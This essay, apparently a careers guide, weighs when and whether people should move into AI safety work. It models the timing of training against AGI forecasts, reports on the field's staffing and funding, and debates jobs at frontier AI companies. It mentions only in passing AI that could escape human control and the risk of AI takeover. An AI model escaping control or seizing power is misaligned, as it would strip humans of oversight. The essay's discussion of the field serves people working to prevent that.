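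**A junior policy post.** Todd thinks someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. The table's two policy rows use these figures, and their totals differ almost ninefold. At 10 times, the post is worth less than direct work because the first ten years contribute so little. At 100 times, it is worth far more than any other option, but nearly all the value comes from the 25-year case. A person considering this path should therefore ask how many junior officials reach such a position, because Todd's figures describe those who do. Someone who can help write AI rules in the first year would also contribute much more than the table assumes if advanced AI arrives early.

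**Founding an organisation.** Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Few organisations do that well, so a founder should allow for failure. In the table, a failed founder takes an ordinary job after two years, which makes founding about as valuable as a doctorate. If failure instead left the founder unable to contribute, the total would fall from 26 to 20.8. Founding is also one of the better paths in the three-year case, if the organisation can do useful work within two years.

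**A mid-career move.** An experienced person may need only a few months to become useful, so the early arrival of advanced AI matters less to this decision than to the others. Todd recommends taking a short course on the field, talking to people at organisations that might hire, applying for many jobs, and doing a small piece of real work to show employers. He suggests asking the people at those organisations how to become the best candidate for a particular job within three months.

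Some paid programmes take about that long. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) includes an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Application periods are short, and many of the winter programmes had closed by October. Someone who waits for the next round could easily lose half a year, which would reduce the table's total by 1.5 units.

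Todd admits that many of these jobs are very competitive. Those who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or help from their present job by giving money, explaining the issues to others or building political support. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, gives METR as an example of where donations could help, because it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter.

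### When a careers adviser picks one problem

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but also advised people on pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. It made the change because it thought that AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place.

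The organisation kept its older advice online but planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that other causes would suffer and called the change a bet that might not pay off. It also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

One commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement was saddened by the decision and wanted a separate organisation for AGI instead. The commenter argued that nobody could quickly replace 80,000 Hours, which had thirteen years of experience, a trusted name and a prominent place in search results, so promising people might no longer find their way into other important fields. The commenter added that if transformative AI really was five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not those experts believed the forecast.

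A staff member replied that the organisation had considered a separate website and might still create one. But it also had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, and the website didn't convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. The staff member accepted that a narrower focus could put off the organisation's usual audience, and that this might even reduce its impact on AI. On the other hand, the organisation might reach new people and miss fewer opportunities to work on what it considered the most important problem.

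The commenter makes a good point about experts. A specialist in preventing pandemics who already produces 3 units of useful work a year would lose years by retraining for work less suited to their skills. The reply partly accepts this, since 80,000 Hours still covers work on pandemics and nuclear weapons that would help in a world with advanced AI. But an organisation that no longer researches other careers can't tell a reader whether one of them would be better, so someone unsure about AI should also ask an adviser who covers other causes.

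The announcement first called AGI "by 2030" plausible. In early 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade" because it now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above 50%. It kept the same strategy. By November, other forecasters had moved sharply towards earlier dates. An adviser who changed strategy with each revision would have given people conflicting advice within the same year.

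### Which arrival date to aim for

Todd's advice in 2026 is less tied to a single date. He describes three scenarios. In the fastest, AI automates AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In a slower one, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress might stall for decades.

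Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because it is the most dangerous, the world is least prepared for it, and people can change plans later without having lost much if it doesn't happen. Todd finds this argument reasonable but points out that a student who has just started university might not graduate before 2029, when AGI arrives in that scenario. That student can probably help much more in the middle scenario. Established people, whose abilities are growing more slowly, have better reason to focus on the fastest one.

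The best year to aim for is the one in which the product of a person's ability to help, the leverage of their work and the probability that advanced AI arrives is greatest. Todd puts it roughly as the point where rising ability crosses falling leverage. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in any year and the leverage of a unit of work falls by 20 per cent a year. Suppose also that a young person's ability grows by 60 per cent in the first year, then by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Ability must grow by more than 25 per cent a year to outweigh the loss of leverage, so the best year is four years away. An older colleague whose ability grows by only 10 per cent a year should aim for the earliest date at which they can help.

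For the same reason, the November forecasts should affect people differently. They raise the estimated probability of the fastest scenario, which is a good reason for an experienced researcher to act at once. A new student has less reason to respond, because they could do almost nothing in that scenario even if it is more likely.

In a 2026 essay, a first-year university student worked through a simple version of this choice. The student gave short and medium timelines equal chances and compared rushing into technical research with staying in education and building foundations.

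| Path | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Expected value at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush into research | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Prepare for longer | 0 | 50 | 25 |

With these figures, rushing is better only if the chance of a short timeline is above about 91 per cent. The student stressed that the numbers were made up and that other people should use their own.

The result depends on the 50, which assumes that longer preparation makes the student 25 times as effective as rushing on a medium timeline. If preparation were worth 7 on that timeline, the two paths would tie at even odds, and if it were worth 5, rushing would win whenever a short timeline had more than a 37.5 per cent chance. The student also assumed that someone who rushes achieves less on the medium timeline than on the short one, because they have used up their savings without learning the foundations. That may happen, but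 a year of research might equally teach someone what they need to study. Before relying on such a calculation, a student could ask a few people who took each path what the extra years had added.

### Choices that keep options open

Since the date is uncertain, a career path is worth more if a person can leave it without losing what they have gained. In Todd's example, Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford, explored several careers, and joined the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests government policies. She then moved into AI policy and eventually led that work at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Her policy experience would still have been useful if she had never worked on AI.

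Writing, management, statistics and programming are useful in many jobs, though AI is changing what programmers do. Expertise in the internal politics of one AI company is riskier, since that company might not lead the field in 2035. Todd looks for skills that are hard to automate completely, become more useful as AI improves, serve a large unmet need, and take other people a long time to learn. Savings also help, because a person with six months' expenses can accept a short fellowship or leave a job that has stopped being useful.

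Super Data Science's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* also mentions Todd's "ABZ" plan for deep uncertainty. Plan A is the path a person most wants to try, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a fallback that pays the bills if neither works. For example, someone might apply for AI safety fellowships, take a government data job if none accepts them, and stay on good terms with their current employer so they can return if necessary.

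Keeping options open can turn into endless preparation. In the first example, a person who has tripled their output through four years of training might consider another four. The second course would have to raise their output from 3 units a year to more than 4.4 to be worth the delay. People who keep adding qualifications may have enjoyed studying more than they expect to enjoy the work.

### Evidence that should change a plan

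News about AI should affect people differently depending on how much training they have left. Suppose the remaining training takes *s* years and multiplies annual output by *m*. Finishing it is better than leaving now for direct work only if AI is more than

*ms*/(*m* − 1)

years away. Training that triples output needs a horizon of more than six years if four years remain, but only a year and a half if one year remains. If reliable evidence showed that AI would arrive in three years, a first-year student should therefore leave, while a student with a year to go should finish. If the training raises output by only half, the horizons are 12 years and 3.

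Forecasts change too often for anyone to rethink a career after each one. It makes more sense to review the plan perhaps once a year, and before any commitment that is hard to reverse, and to decide in advance what evidence would matter. Lifland's group has used several indicators, including how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, those companies' revenue, and the length of the tasks AI can complete. In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred the first and said that task length had serious weaknesses as a guide. Several indicators moving together should therefore count for more than one dramatic test result.

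*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows how waiting for confirmation can go wrong. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, which proved too slow, and he had corrected this by the end of 2025. A student who had adjusted their plans halfway in early 2025, perhaps by choosing a shorter course or a more relevant topic, would have been well placed to go further a year later.

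Without a deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. If nothing close has appeared by then, that would be evidence for longer timelines, and people should give more weight to long projects again. A law or international agreement that slowed development would justify the same change sooner, since the shortest forecasts assume no such slowdown.

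Some of the most useful evidence is about the person rather than AI. A good job offer shows that someone can already contribute, which weakens the case for further training. A year of rejections suggests that their direct work would currently be worth much less than they assumed. If they find that AI can already do most of what a course teaches, they should expect less from the course, even if their forecast for AGI hasn't changed.

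## Who should move into the work

A job offer from an AI safety organisation is good evidence that someone can contribute, but they might do more good by turning it down if they would achieve more in their present job or if the organisation has another candidate who is nearly as good. A person can believe that AI risk deserves far more attention and still leave the work to others.

Anyone thinking of moving into the work needs to know not only how serious the risk is, but also whether the field is still short of people, whether it can use another person, how well the work suits them, what they would do otherwise, and who would take the post if they didn't.

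### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 on technical research and 500 on everything else. The same author estimated 400 for 2022, so the field has grown by about 40 per cent a year. Both estimates count staff at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss many people who study the subject at universities or on their own.

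AI companies employ some of these people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought that everyone working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figures as roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. The count has no clear definition of safety work, so it may combine people who study loss of control with people who stop chatbots from giving harmful advice. Some of the 373 are probably also among the 1,100, so the two figures can't simply be added.

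Money has grown faster than staff. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, keeps a running table of donors to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
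| Eight smaller funders | About $67 million | About $202 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

These totals leave out governments' and AI companies' own spending on safety. They also include some money twice, because funders give to one another, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. The figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone is about twice the $205 million that Transformer reported for the period since January 2024, so the two must include different grants.

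Much more money may be coming. The OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic have about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to an estimate reported by The Next Web. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, that would be $37 billion across all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates that $6.84 billion a year of the new wealth might reach AI safety, strictly defined, with a sharp rise in 2028. That estimate depends entirely on the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and either could lose value before anyone gives it away. In 2022, people left their jobs to start AI safety projects with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed a few months later.

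AI safety is less neglected than it was. If returns are logarithmic, one more person in 2025 added only 36 per cent as much as in 2022 (400/1,100). Someone who found the case for joining barely persuasive in 2022 would need a better reason now, such as a higher chance of advanced AI arriving early. But someone who thought in 2022 that AI safety work was ten times as valuable as their alternative would still think it 3.6 times as valuable.

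The field is also still small compared with the industry whose products it studies. The four companies in Olson's count employed about ten times as many people as the whole field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 staff by November 2026. The $1.85 billion that donors expect to give this year is about 0.3 per cent of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. AI safety no longer seems obscure or short of money, but it would be hard to argue that the world is spending too much on it. These figures don't show whether the field lacks a particular kind of worker.

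### Many applicants and unfilled posts

Newcomers usually enter technical research through a fellowship that pairs them with experienced researchers for a few months. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Transformer reports that MATS, a fellowship whose applications rose about twentyfold in three years, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier. Some will do more than one fellowship, and others will take jobs elsewhere. Even if only half wanted permanent posts in AI safety, the field would have to double in about a year to employ them. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. That is encouraging, but they came from a prestigious programme and had fewer competitors than this year's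 fellows will.

An applicant with a 3 per cent chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The same strong candidates tend to get several offers, so most people's chances are lower. But a rejection isn't strong evidence that someone is unsuitable. Reviewers have little time for each application, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Personal connections matter too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, told Transformer that it's much easier to take someone he knows, because he would have to vet a stranger.

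Employers complain of a shortage of talent, mostly of experienced people. The field needs more senior researchers who can supervise all the juniors, and more research managers, who needn't be outstanding researchers themselves. It also needs information security specialists, experienced political operators, people who understand both the technology and policy, and heads of operations. Jobs for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer considers suitable. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects get grants, and they miss good projects because they don't have enough time.

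These shortages limit how fast the field can take on beginners. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, adding one senior makes room for three more juniors, while adding juniors well beyond that ratio helps very little.

Leaders in the field want more effort outside technical research. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a survey about where resources should go. Of these, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by AI itself, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned the other way. Asked to pick up to three of 14 kinds of work that should get significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the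 United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent. In papers for the summit, writers broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talent than of money.

The leaders may have ranked technical research low because they thought it had enough people already, not because they thought it unimportant. The question was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, and others a growing one. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and complained that well-known members of the group had circulated papers beforehand promoting the most popular answer. The survey is a useful guide to what one influential circle would fund, but it isn't a good reason for a student with a gift for mathematics to become a lobbyist.

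### What one person adds

In its early years, 80,000 Hours made much of "replaceability", the argument that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations adds fewer than 100 to the number of lives saved, because another surgeon would have performed many of them if she had chosen a different career. It later backed away from this argument. Todd (2015) explained in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the job unfilled. The effect also varies so much between jobs that 80,000 Hours preferred to emphasise how well a career suits a person and how important its cause is.

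How easily a person can be replaced probably varies more in AI safety than in most fields. A fellowship with a hundred applicants for three places can easily find someone else, but an organisation that has spent a year looking for a head of operations probably can't.

Suppose a pandemic specialist is considering an AI safety job, and a unit of work on AI risk does five times as much good as a unit of work on pandemics.

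| | Present job | AI safety job |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by one unit of work | 1 | 5 |
| Specialist's output per year | 10 | 3 |
| Good done, ignoring replacements | 10 | 15 |
| Next-best candidate's output per year | 4 | 2.5 |
| Good added by having the specialist | 6 | 2.5 |

The specialist would do more good by staying, by 6 to 2.5, because the next-best candidate for the AI job would do nearly as well there, and the specialist would be much harder to replace in the present job. The AI job is ahead, by 15 to 10, only if replacements are ignored. Staying would remain better unless AI work did more than 12 times as much good per unit.

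Modest changes to these assumptions would reverse the answer. If the specialist could produce 4 units a year in the AI job, moving would add 7.5. Moving would also be better if there were more than a 28 per cent chance that the AI job would otherwise stay empty. The runner-up might also find another AI safety job. If they added 1 unit there, the specialist's move would be worth 7.5 in total, though the runner-up for the pandemic job should be counted the same way. An applicant can learn some of this by asking the employer how close the next candidate was and what would happen to the post if the applicant declined it.

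People disagree about how much weight to give fit. Brewer contrasts the view that fit should largely settle the choice with the view that a person should mainly ask where more work would achieve the most. People who hold the second view are suspicious when the work someone enjoys most also turns out to be the most important. The suspicion is fair, but it concerns bias in how people estimate their own output. In the example, fit matters because the specialist produces 10 units in one job and 3 in the other, whether or not they enjoy either.

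### Jobs at the companies building AI

Some of the most sought-after safety jobs are at the companies that many safety researchers consider most dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) calls the question complicated. Staff at these companies may have access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than elsewhere. They can also influence how a company tests and releases its systems, and other companies may copy those practices. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 tying its safeguards to its models' abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones.

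Most jobs at an AI company mainly help it succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. These include jobs in sales, recruitment and communications as well as building models. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding such jobs unless a person thoroughly trusts the company, but considers some jobs in safety research, security and internal policy among the most useful anywhere. (80,000 Hours' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.) Even safety research can speed up AI development, because companies sell more of a system that does what people want.

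80,000 Hours isn't convinced when people defend taking a job that advances AI by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. An AI company presumably hires an applicant because it expects them to do the job better than the next person, which is bad if the job is harmful. AI companies' high salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that they are short of good people.

Another defence is that one person hardly matters. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more would increase such work by only 1/6,000, while the experience could make that person much more useful to AI safety later. But even a small share of the harm could be large. If those 6,000 people together raised the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points, each person's equal share would be about 67,000 expected deaths. A safety researcher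 among 600 who together lowered the chance by 5 points would save ten times as many lives in expectation. The plan could therefore do more good than harm, but only if the person moves to safety work and is good at it.

Pay can make it harder for employees to leave an AI company or speak against its interests. Companies often reward people for staying, and someone whose savings are mostly in company shares loses money if regulation hurts the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Employees' views can also change, either because they hear good arguments or because their colleagues all think the same way.

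The dispute became much more public in November 2026. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also said Anthropic had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories, who agree on little else, include Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible, as well as Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey.

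Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

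An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially and making companies compete to be safe. The spread of safety policies after 2023 is some evidence for this. But the charge about the dropped commitments concerns whether a company in that race can keep its promises when they become expensive, and the reply doesn't address that.

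The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller defence of working at Anthropic when he joined in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI system, Claude. He thinks the technology has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he thinks the world is probably better with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like, because the company is unusually likely to share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation. He also argues that someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, so the company's record doesn't settle whether a particular person should join.

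He accepts several drawbacks. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI risk, which leaves fewer for governments and non-profits and may make researchers reluctant to criticise it. His presence may also make the company look safer than he thinks it is. To limit this, he published his disagreements and agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about everything except his work there. He also promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He wrote this before the changes of February 2026, so he wasn't responding to them.

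Carlsmith is right that a bad company can contain good jobs, but the complaint about reputation applies especially to safety staff, because a respected safety researcher lends the company credibility even if their research achieves nothing. Someone who joins should therefore be able to name what they can do there that they couldn't do elsewhere, and decide beforehand what would make them leave. Leaving can itself be useful. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, says in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that such government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, so a good applicant may be harder to replace there than at a company that pays far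 more.

### Work besides technical research

People without a background in machine learning may be able to fill some of the field's worst gaps. A lawyer or civil servant who knows how a bill becomes law already has a skill that is hard to learn from books. But many policy jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or residence in Washington or Brussels. Advocacy, which Elmore argues is useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, needs people who can organise a campaign and work with politicians of different parties. Good writers and speakers can explain the risk to people who will never read a research paper.

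Operations staff handle hiring, contracts, money and events. If a head of operations lets an organisation employ four more researchers, the post adds as much work each year as those four researchers do, which is more than most research jobs add. Finance and legal teams often hire people from outside AI safety, but jobs running fellowships or recruiting usually require a good knowledge of the field, and few programmes teach it to people who aren't researchers.

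Donating lets a person help without changing jobs. Money is less scarce than experienced staff, but Berger told Semafor that research organisations such as Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Small donors can also support projects that the largest funder avoids because of its public position. Giving sooner may also achieve more. If annual funding rises from $1.85 billion to about $6.84 billion and returns are logarithmic, a dollar given this year achieves about 3.7 times as much as one given after the rise.

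### Good reasons to stay put

80,000 Hours doesn't think everyone should work on AI. When it turned its own efforts towards AGI, it pointed readers interested in other causes to advisers such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. It also suggested that people in any field consider whether their projects would bring benefits soon enough if AGI arrived within a decade. A vaccine researcher might stay in the field but choose a trial that finishes in three years over one that takes twelve.

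Eli Lifland, whose forecasts moved so far towards early arrival, was also reluctant in 2022 to draw people away from useful work they cared about. Motivation affects how much people produce and how long they stay. Suppose the pandemic specialist could produce 4 units a year in the AI job, enough to make moving the better choice in the example, but would lose interest and leave the field after two years. The move would then add 15 units in total, less than the specialist would add in three years at the present job.

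Experienced people with skills that employers can't find have the strongest reason to move, especially if others could take over their present work. A recent graduate who wants to do technical research faces far more competition and may have to spend a year applying. Someone who is already hard to replace in important work may contribute more by donating to a safety organisation or giving it a few hours' advice than by changing careers.
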